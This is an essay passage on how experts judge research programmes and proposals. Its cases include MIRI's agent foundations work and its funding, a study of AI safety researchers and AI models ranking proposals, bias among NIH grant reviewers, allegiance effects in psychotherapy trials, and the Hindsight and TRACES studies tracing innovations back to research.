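Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He estimated a 10% chance that agent foundations, if it reached maturity, would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He would have put the chance at about 20% if people were doing little other safety research, but he thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He also knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix a real AI system.

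Dewey thought the small number of AI researchers advocating for agent foundations counted against it. He noticed a problem with this argument, because professional philosophers had mostly ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was very good. He still gave weight to the advisers' doubts, since they cared about alignment and had clearly understood the papers. He also gave weight to the confidence of MIRI's researchers, who were thoughtful and had been right about AI risk early, so he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance as low as 1%.

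Soares replied that small choices early in a design can cause trouble for decades. He cited how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that was still a major source of security flaws. The example shows that neglecting foundations can do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that MIRI was studying the right foundations.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, for two main reasons. One was a favourable review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the reviewer as an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had now made more grants in the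 field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

If experts rarely recognise good work in agent foundations, a favourable review is much stronger evidence than an unfavourable one. With the first set of figures above, a reviewer is impressed 20% of the time if MIRI has made progress and 5% of the time if it hasn't. A single favourable review would raise the probability of progress from 50% to 80%. But a funder that keeps consulting reviewers will eventually find one who is impressed. If it consulted ten such reviewers and we learned only that at least one was impressed, the probability would be 69%. The reviewer in this case was also interested in AI safety, and so was a less independent judge than most machine-learning researchers.

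Even after the review, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisers, on balance, left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That was enough to settle a $1,000 bet. A sceptical MIRI donor had bet at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of the research wouldn't be more favourable. The donor lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

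The later grants are weaker evidence about agent foundations than their size suggests. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million in 2020. Both times, Open Philanthropy saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. The grants also supported MIRI as a whole, and by then agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main work.

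### MIRI's verdict on itself

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI (2024) repeated the verdict in a strategy update. The verdict was on that programme and not on agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a small scale in 2021 and 2022. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

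MIRI's priorities have since moved further from research of any kind. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its new priority was public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had begun cutting back its alignment research in late 2020.

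MIRI had no obvious interest in giving up its own programme, but it had lost hope in technical research as a whole. It judged that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. So its change of strategy is evidence that agent foundations hadn't solved alignment, but not that MIRI thought the rival agendas were better.

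In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become fundamental to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a later research push was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Admitting this makes the praise more credible, but ideas can influence discussions without making AI safer. When another commenter asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee offered only general lessons and said MIRI preferred to try unusual things without fully justifying each one.

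Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with its turn to policy. In a note to the 2024 update, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help with theories to support safety standards. A commenter on the update thought the field was giving up too early. The commenter argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form their own line of attack on alignment, many with similar assumptions, and that physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. Like Newton and Darwin in the argument over interpretability, the ether example comes from a selected sample of successes. The small number of people who have tried is a better argument, because it makes their failure weak evidence against the whole approach.

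By 2025 agent foundations was a small field. Shallow Review, a website that catalogues safety research, lists ten papers on it, compared with 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and names no funder. Non-specialists compiled the accompanying *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) and spent only about two hours on each topic, so they may have missed some funders. The website separately lists a related theoretical agenda that Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote *Optimal Predictors*, works on with two others. The agenda's funders include two British government bodies and Coefficient Giving, which found agent foundations unpromising in 2016.

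### If deep learning came first

The advisers agreed most strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Halfway through that period, the condition looks likely to hold. All the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, and METR thinks Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Even at MIRI, which polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years, or 2032.

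The advisers also seem to have been right about what would follow, since the main safety methods that companies use, such as RLHF, written constitutions and monitoring, don't depend on a theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI had partly accepted the point in 2016, when it started a separate research agenda for a scenario it considered pessimistic, in which advanced AI came soon and resembled the deep learning of the day.

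Machine-learning researchers tend to be optimistic about machine learning, but a reader who discounted the advisers' view for that reason in 2016 would have been mistaken. The same was true of the forecasts by AGI researchers. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano helped develop RLHF, so besides forecasting, they contributed to the future in which agent foundations was least likely to be useful.

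Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first more easily than they believed, and the past decade counts heavily against that. He also thought AI smarter than people would be much harder to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The success of deep learning doesn't refute this second belief. METR's view that the risk in 2026 was low doesn't settle it either, because METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough. The advisers could have been right that agent foundations wouldn't help in time but too hopeful about the machine-learning approaches they preferred.

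## Ranking research proposals before the work is done

The reviewers of MIRI's research could read finished papers, but funders usually have to choose from a few pages of plans before the work is done. Two studies, one of AI safety proposals and one of medical grant applications, give some idea of how well experts judge such plans.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

For *TASTE* (2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score proposals for four-month projects. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They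 then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Whenever a researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, Baig and colleagues checked whether the two researchers in the other pair had the same preference. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. For preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. The 68% figure rests on only 65 comparisons, and one researcher supplied about half of the strongly held preferences. With samples this small, the increase could easily be chance.

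Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers were guessing. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, each researcher picks it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers are each right 62% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree 53% of the time. Researchers who agree only slightly more often than chance can therefore be this accurate, and a majority vote among five of them would be right 72% of the time. But the calculation fails if they make the same mistakes, because then they can agree without being right. People who joined a field for similar reasons probably do share some mistakes.

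Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about what would work, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from researchers weighing a proposal's importance, tractability (how feasible it is) and novelty differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. After talking it over, both kept roughly their original rankings.

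About a third of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or because both researchers found the text confusing (6%). More time would have helped with these, and a reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the AI models tested later had the resources to form a considered opinion. Self-selection should have the most effect on disputes about what works. Doing the research would settle many of those, but no experiment can determine how much novelty is worth compared with feasibility.

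The researchers agreed more often when they saw a large difference between proposals. When one of them rated two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion, the other pair of researchers shared the preference 83% of the time, though there were fewer than 20 such comparisons. The task was harder than sorting good ideas from bad ones, because AI models had already cut 80 candidates for each question to three, which probably removed the worst.

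### Could an AI model be a disinterested judge?

An AI model has no salary or reputation that depends on an agenda, so a funder might hope for a neutral opinion from one. To test models' judgement, Baig and colleagues made a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals. The answer counted as right for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these answers 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored between 41% and 59%, too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

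Some of the errors occurred because the models did not follow instructions. They tended to prefer whichever proposal better answered the research question, although they had been told not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points.

A score of 100% would show only that a model agreed with insiders. If the researchers overrate proposals about interpretability, for instance, a model has to overrate them too to get that score. One researcher supplied about 40% of the right answers, so a model can also improve its score by learning that person's tastes. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66% when Baig and colleagues showed it examples of the researchers' scores. Models given such examples often reasoned about which techniques a particular researcher liked,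 which is unlikely to help a funder judge proposals.

The models may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own answers on importance (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' answers on importance (0.07 to 0.23), but more strongly with the models' answers on novelty (0.36 to 0.51). One possible explanation, which the benchmark assumes, is that the models are poor judges of importance. Another is that the researchers were drawn to novel ideas that would do less to make AI safe.

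According to Anthropic's blog post on the benchmark, the team had to treat human judgement as the truth, so it looked for cases where people agree. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but it removes many of the contested cases, where a funder would most want a neutral judge.

Newer models may already agree with experts as much as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 domains, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the benchmark, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores.

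AI judges can have biases of their own, though. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three older models with human experts. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything acceptable and rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. The models did better when comparing two ideas directly, but their preferences in these comparisons shifted when the question was reworded. Models also presumably learn about a field largely from what its insiders have written, so they may reproduce the insiders' enthusiasm even though they don't have the same stake in the field.

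Other tests use a different standard, but standards that insiders don't influence are hard to find. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models' ideas matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. But researchers choose to publish on topics they already think worthwhile, so a model could match their papers perfectly and reproduce all their misjudgements. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, used how quickly papers gain citations. Leading models predicted this badly, and its creators suspected that the measure itself was flawed.

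A more promising approach is to train models to forecast which ideas will succeed in experiments, as in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Experimental results don't depend on whether insiders like an idea. This approach works best when an experiment can give a quick, measurable answer, and much research on the risks of future AI can't be tested that way.

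### Separating favouritism from knowledge

Danielle Li compared reviewers' judgements of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with what happened afterwards. Her study covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of which were funded. As the opening section described, reviewers favoured applicants whose work they had recently cited, but also judged those applicants' proposals more accurately.

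Li first used a model to show why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows to be biased. Suppose the quality of applications is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the committee can get a value of 6 by spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer knows each application's true quality but gets a personal benefit B if it wins, so he recommends everything above 6 − B. If B is 2, he recommends everything above 4. Those applications are worth 7 on average, so the committee should follow his advice, even though some are worth less than 6. If B is 5, he recommends everything above 1, the average falls to 5.5, and the committee should ignore him. The advice stops being useful when B reaches 4.

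Favouritism and knowledge affect different applicants. Favouritism raises an applicant's chances whatever the quality of the application, while better knowledge helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + dQR

where Q is the application's quality and R is 1 if a reviewer is close to the applicant and 0 otherwise. Favouritism appears in c, and d measures how much more closely funding follows quality when a reviewer knows the area.

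Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so if the measure of quality misses some of what makes those scientists good, their success will look like favouritism. To avoid this problem, Li used the difference in influence between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members, who serve four-year terms, have more influence, but both groups have similar scientific records. She compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited. If two permanent members had cited one applicant and two temporary members had cited another, the first applicant's advantage should come from more influential reviewers rather than better work.

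Li also needed to know the quality of rejected applications. The large grants she studied require such strong preliminary results that applicants have often nearly finished some of the research. So she searched for papers on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, since these could hardly have depended on the grant, and counted their citations up to 2008.

Her draft estimated that each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, which is less than one percentage point because only about a quarter of applications succeeded. The link between quality and funding was over 50 percent stronger for applicants close to at least one permanent member. Ignoring these connections would have removed both effects and lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent, close to the published estimate of about 3 percent.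 The published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Even that small advantage may be overstated. Established scientists attract citations partly because they are established, which Li notes could make favouritism towards them look justified. Her estimate also covers only people who applied. Li told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. She also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that scientists who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. Barring close reviewers could therefore have long-term benefits that are not counted in the 3% estimate.

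It is also unclear whether reviewers favour their subject or the people they know. *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied how the overlap between a reviewer's expertise and a medical proposal affects the score. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites experimental evidence from blinded reviews that reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were, and she defined closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work, so some of the favouritism she found may have been personal.

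Hiding names or excluding colleagues might not solve the problem. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) used data from the publisher PLOS and found that reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, with each step closer to the author in the co-author network. They argue that reviewers also favour their own school of thought, whose members may never have worked together.

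### Agreement and later results

Experts' advance judgements have some predictive value. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that among funded NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. But Lab Manager's *Researchers*, a news article, describes a reanalysis of only the top 20% of grants, in which the best-ranked projects gained few more citations than the lowest-ranked. Reviewers could distinguish the top 20% from the bottom half, but funders with little money must choose among the strongest applications, where reviewers' rankings help least. Similarly, the safety researchers agreed much more about large differences in quality than about small ones.

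Baig and colleagues have no later results to compare with their researchers' preferences, so they can't tell whether a researcher judges proposals well or just shares popular opinions. They could test this by having people carry out a random sample of the proposals, including some that the researchers disliked. Twenty projects at the programme's usual scale of two people for four months would take more than 13 person-years, although AI agents could now do part of the work. Somebody would then have to decide which results had made AI safer. Li's measure avoids that decision only by relying on citations, which come largely from the same field and so may share its biases.

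Li also compared applicants only within committees, so she couldn't detect a committee that overrated its whole subject. The NIH partly guards against this by converting each score into a percentile among applications to the same committee. Its institutes then fund applications in order of percentile, so a committee can't win more grants for its subject by giving everyone high marks. But a subject's share of the money depends heavily on the number of applicants, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the subject's value, as in the entry model.

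## Psychotherapy trials run by believers in the therapy

In psychotherapy, the person who invented a treatment often also trains the therapists, runs the trial and writes up the results. A grant reviewer who overrates a method has less direct influence, because they can only help other people study it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much the inventor's involvement distorts the evidence. They can study the question better than AI safety researchers can, because both believers and non-believers have run randomised trials of the same kinds of therapy. On average, believers report better results, though the gap is modest and some of it may reflect skill.

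### How to measure belief

Few researchers state their allegiance, or prior attachment, to one of the treatments they test, so others have to infer it. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, describe four ways to do this: interviewing the researchers, interviewing their colleagues, reading their earlier publications, and looking for signs in the trial report itself. Recent studies mostly use trial reports, which are easy to get. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, scored them from 0 to 5:

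| Score | Evidence of allegiance to a therapy |
|---|---|
| 5 | An author developed it and trained or supervised the therapists |
| 4 | An author developed it but didn't train or supervise them |
| 3 | An author advocated it and trained or supervised them |
| 2 | An author only advocated it, or its therapists were better trained or more experienced |
| 1 | The report explains it more fully than the alternative |
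| 0 | No apparent preference |

If the report said too little, they checked its references for earlier work by the same researchers in support of the therapy.

Of 1,198 trials, 793 (66%) scored at least 1, but the researchers disclosed their allegiance in only 25 of those. The 66% may be too high for psychotherapy as a whole, because Dragioti and colleagues took the trials only from meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) that included at least one allegiant trial. In 50 of the 146 meta-analyses, at least one author had co-written an allegiant trial that the meta-analysis included.

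Drug researchers can keep belief from affecting treatment by giving every patient an identical-looking pill, so that neither patient nor doctor knows who got the drug. A therapist, however, has to know which therapy she is giving. *Double-Blinding and Bias in Medication and Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Trials* argues that nobody can effectively double-blind a psychotherapy trial, and that this is a serious weakness for conditions such as depression, where the outcome is a subjective rating. Researchers can use raters who don't know which treatment each patient received, but that won't stop a therapist from trying harder with the therapy that she, or the person who trained her, believes in.

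### How much better believers' results are

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses of the link between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and trial results. The average correlation was 0.26, which means that allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results (0.26 squared). A well-known estimate from 1999 was 69%.

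A correlation r can also be converted into a standardised difference between two groups of equal size:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.262 is equivalent to d = 0.54. So if researchers favoured a therapy in half of its trials and not in the other half, the average results of the two halves would differ by 0.54 standard deviations. This standard deviation measures how much results vary between trials. Psychotherapists usually express the benefit of a treatment using a different one, which measures how much patients vary. A difference of 0.54 on that scale would be very large, about as much as mindfulness therapy achieves over no treatment.

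The correlation was much the same for different treatments, groups of patients and ways of measuring allegiance. But Goldberg and Tucker (2020) explain in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* that researchers who believed in allegiance bias found a stronger link in their meta-analyses. These researchers may have been better at spotting allegiance, or their belief may have influenced how they scored it, and it is hard to tell which.

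Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) concluded in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* that researchers' allegiance to a therapy made effects almost 30% larger. They took 30 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine, and compared the trials run by allegiant researchers in each one with the rest. The 240 trials tested a therapy mainly against a waiting list, usual care or a placebo.

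"30% larger" is a loose description of that figure, which is a ratio of two odds ratios, 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Suppose 30% of patients recover without therapy, and therapy doubles the odds of recovery in trials without allegiance. Then 46% of treated patients recover in those trials. In trials with allegiance, therapy multiplies the odds by 2.62, and 53% recover. The benefit grows from 16 extra recoveries per hundred patients to 23, an increase of over 40%. For a weak therapy that raised the odds by only a fifth, the same ratio would more than double the benefit, from 4 extra recoveries per hundred to 10. The usual conversion makes 1.31 equal to about 0.15 standard deviations of patients' scores, which is small compared with the effect of a good therapy but about as large as many of the differences between therapies.

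The results also varied widely around the average. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the allegiant trials had the worse results. For cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which has been tested more than most therapies, the ratio was only 1.07 and could easily have been due to chance. An earlier review of cognitive therapy for depression found a strong allegiance effect in trials from before 1987 but not in later ones, so the effect may fade as a therapy becomes established. The ratio was highest, at 2.39, where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. Lesser signs of allegiance, such as training therapists in somebody else's therapy, had no clear effect. Bias could explain this pattern, but so could skill, because a therapy's developer is probably both its keenest supporter and its best teacher.

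### Do researchers just prefer what works?

Allegiance might also result from earlier findings. A researcher who has seen one therapy outperform another in several trials will reasonably prefer it, and if it is better, it will probably do better in the next trial too. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* warns against treating allegiance as a proven cause when it may only be a confound, something that happens to accompany the real cause.

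Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this explanation by looking only at therapies that seemed to work equally well. They found 29 direct comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). If researchers prefer a therapy only because it is better, their allegiance shouldn't predict which one does better in a trial when the two are equally effective. But allegiance still explained 12% of the variation in results.

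The test relies on the therapies being equal, but small differences could remain, and researchers might know about them. The results also varied little, so 12% of the variation is small in absolute terms. Researchers usually write their reports after seeing the results, so they may praise a therapy in the introduction because it did better in the trial. Goldberg and Tucker cite earlier work that checked for this by measuring allegiance from researchers' previous publications instead, and found a similar link with results.

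Dragioti and colleagues' ratio is also hard to explain by researchers preferring better therapies, because each meta-analysis pooled trials of broadly the same kind of therapy for the same condition. In the allegiant trials, though, the therapy's developers may have delivered it better than other people could, in which case their patients' extra improvement was real.

### Giving the rival therapy a poor chance

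If the gap comes from bias, it should shrink as trials become more careful. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder and three colleagues, 2011) examined this in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. The team rated how careful each comparison was, including whether researchers had assigned patients at random, how many patients each therapist saw, and whether both therapies had equal support. Allegiance predicted results more strongly in the weaker comparisons. Part of this link was explained by differences in the two treatments' conceptual quality, which broadly means how far each was a proper therapy with its own rationale. Researchers seem to have tested a complete version of the therapy they favoured against a less complete version of its rival.

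This can happen without dishonesty. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* suggests that a researcher's enthusiasm may make therapists more committed to one treatment than the other. A sensible design decision can also weaken the comparison treatment. In one trial that Goldberg and Tucker describe, the researchers compared mindfulness with a health education programme after removing the programme's relaxation and meditation exercises, which might have overlapped with mindfulness. That made the comparison cleaner, but may also have made the programme less helpful.

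Dragioti and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with this. The allegiance effect disappeared in trials that had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended (a ratio of 0.99), and was larger in trials that hadn't (1.54). But it was no smaller in trials of higher overall quality. The two studies' results may differ because the researchers defined quality differently. Dragioti and colleagues' overall rating covered randomisation, blinding and missing data, and a trial can do well on all three and still use a weak version of the rival therapy. Most of their trials also had no rival therapy to weaken, because they compared the treatment with a control such as a waiting list.

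Munder was the lead author of all three studies described here under his name, and his team came to believe that allegiance biases results. If they are right, that belief could have biased their own studies, so other researchers' findings are worth considering too.

### Mindfulness, trauma and humanistic therapy

Goldberg led a 2018 meta-analysis in which mindfulness therapies did better than other active treatments but only equalled those that professional bodies already recognised as evidence-based. He and Tucker then scored the researchers' allegiance in each of its 60 comparisons with other genuine treatments. A treatment gained points if, for example, an author had developed or advocated it or its therapists had received more training, and lost points if the researchers had altered it in a damaging way. The score for a trial was the mindfulness total minus the other treatment's total.

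Overall, mindfulness was ahead by 0.13 standard deviations. Each point of allegiance towards it added 0.10, and the advantage was close to zero where allegiance was absent or balanced. This re-analysis, by researchers who had reported the original advantage, therefore supports an allegiance effect. However, Goldberg and Tucker had expected such an effect, because they thought earlier research had shown that genuine therapies work about equally well.

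Their scale counts extra training and longer treatment as signs of belief, which is a weakness because both might help patients whatever the researcher believes. When Goldberg and Tucker separated advocacy of a therapy from these practical advantages, each predicted better results by itself, but neither was statistically significant once they included both. Unequal treatment may therefore be one way belief affects results, but 60 comparisons were too few to be sure.

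Maddox and Berle used almost the same scale on 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD. They found little allegiance and no significant link with results, and concluded that this literature showed no evidence of bias. But in the 17 trials with an active comparison treatment, each extra point on the allegiance scale was associated with a further 0.07 standard deviations in favour of the therapy. That is close to the 0.10 for mindfulness, which is well within the confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.19, so the two studies' results differ much more in statistical significance than in effect size.

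The therapy beat the active comparisons by 0.25 standard deviations, and allegiance seems to explain only a small part of that. Allegiance favoured the therapy by 0.88 points in the average trial. At 0.07 standard deviations per point, this would account for about 0.06 of the 0.25. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it would account for about 0.17, leaving a small advantage of about 0.08. For mindfulness, the same calculation would attribute most of the lead over other treatments to allegiance.

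In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) re-examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which rely heavily on an empathic relationship with the client, with other kinds. A German scientific board had judged that humanistic therapy wasn't evidence-based, and Schünemann and colleagues suspected that researchers who preferred other therapies had put it at a disadvantage. They found no clear evidence of this, since allegiance made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes. Yet at the end of treatment, humanistic therapy trailed the other therapies by 0.32 standard deviations in studies with allegiance against it and by 0.13 in the remaining studies. At follow-up the figures were 0.37 and 0.16. The difference between the two sets of studies was significant only at follow-up.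 Because the researchers tested many possible influences, one or two would probably have looked significant by chance, but the estimates are all in the same direction as those for mindfulness.

The best evidence that researchers can avoid the problem is a single trial. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, compared three treatments for binge eating disorder at several sites, with investigators who favoured different treatments. The treatments' relative success didn't differ between sites. The investigators had to agree on one design, so none of them could weaken a rival therapy without the others noticing. The trial is good evidence about collaborations between rivals, but not about the more usual trial in which all the investigators favour the same therapy.

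### Radiologists and mammograms

Experts' backgrounds may also affect how they turn evidence into advice. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) examined 12 guidelines on routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 with an average risk of breast cancer. All five panels with a radiologist recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended it and 90% on panels that didn't. Panels were more likely to recommend it if their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

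With only twelve guidelines, all five panels that included a radiologist would have ended up among the eight in favour about 7% of the time even if radiologists made no difference. The difference in the share of primary care doctors is less likely to be due to chance. Radiologists may favour mammograms because they believe in them, earn money from them, or know more about what mammograms can detect. An organisation that already favoured screening might also have been more likely to invite a radiologist. Norris and colleagues can't say which panels gave better advice, but a patient who consulted only one guideline had good reason to ask who wrote it.

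### When the developer runs the benchmark

AI researchers who invent a method usually run the first comparison with its rivals, so most papers that introduce one would score 4 or 5 on Dragioti and colleagues' scale. If they spend weeks tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning the alternative, they bias the comparison much as a psychotherapy researcher does by giving one group of therapists more training. Sparse autoencoders, for example, repeatedly lost their advantage once researchers worked hard on the ordinary method. The psychotherapy trials suggest that the first thing to check in a developer's paper is whether the rival method was tuned as carefully, and that a strong general design doesn't guarantee it was.

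Other parts of the problem should be milder in AI. A linear probe performs equally well whether or not the person running it believes in it, so it has no equivalent of the therapist's enthusiasm. People who rate a model's answers may still need blinding, though. It is also easier to separate a method from its inventor's skill. Nobody can copy a gifted therapist, but outsiders can run exactly the same AI method if its developers publish their code and the trained network.

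The size of the allegiance effect in psychotherapy doesn't carry over to AI safety research, where outcomes are rarely standardised. Fifteen of the 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy measured symptoms with some version of the same clinical interview, so the researchers had little freedom to choose a flattering outcome, and Maddox and Berle could compare the trials. Interpretability researchers often choose their own tasks and scores, as they did when they judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity. They can therefore favour a method by choosing a test that suits it, as well as by how they treat its rival, and they can still choose such a test if they register it in advance. The bias could easily be larger than in psychotherapy.

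Measuring allegiance bias would also require comparisons run by people who didn't invent the method. Dragioti and colleagues had to leave out nine meta-analyses because believers in the therapy had run every trial in them, which left no other results to compare theirs with. A new AI method has the same problem until an outsider tests it.

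## Tracing medical advances back to the research behind them

A research programme is harder to judge than a psychotherapy treatment, which can be compared with another in a trial lasting a few months. The programme's results may become useful only decades later and in combination with many others. Evaluators usually start with a success, such as a new operation or weapon, and trace the research that made it possible. Two US government agencies paid for studies of this kind in the 1960s. The studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about research with no practical aim, and each conclusion suited the agency that had paid for it.

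### Twenty years or a century

The Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for its research money. Teams made up mainly of the department's own staff took 20 military systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, and looked for science and technology that each one used and its predecessor hadn't. They traced these back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They spent about three months on each system, went back no further than the end of the Second World War, and identified 710 events, according to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969).

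Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the study, summarised it for scientists in 1967. They reported that a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events, and that only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which supports a lot of undirected research, funded its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covered magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the researchers traced events as far back as the 1850s. They classed about 70% of these events as "non-mission" research,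 which was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

Hindsight's time limit would have cut off most of that peak. Its report found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. Hindsight also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded anything that both depended on, such as Newton's laws. The report warned that Hindsight couldn't support valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, and Sherwin and Isenson said they weren't questioning its value over 50 years or more.

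The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article defends the shorter window, partly because events in Hindsight's data became rarer the further back the teams looked. If the time limit had cut off many events, one might expect to see more of them near it. But a second peak could still lie beyond the limit, where the TRACES researchers found one. The article's better argument is that old science could have been essential to the inventions of the 1960s even if new science is not as useful to later inventions.

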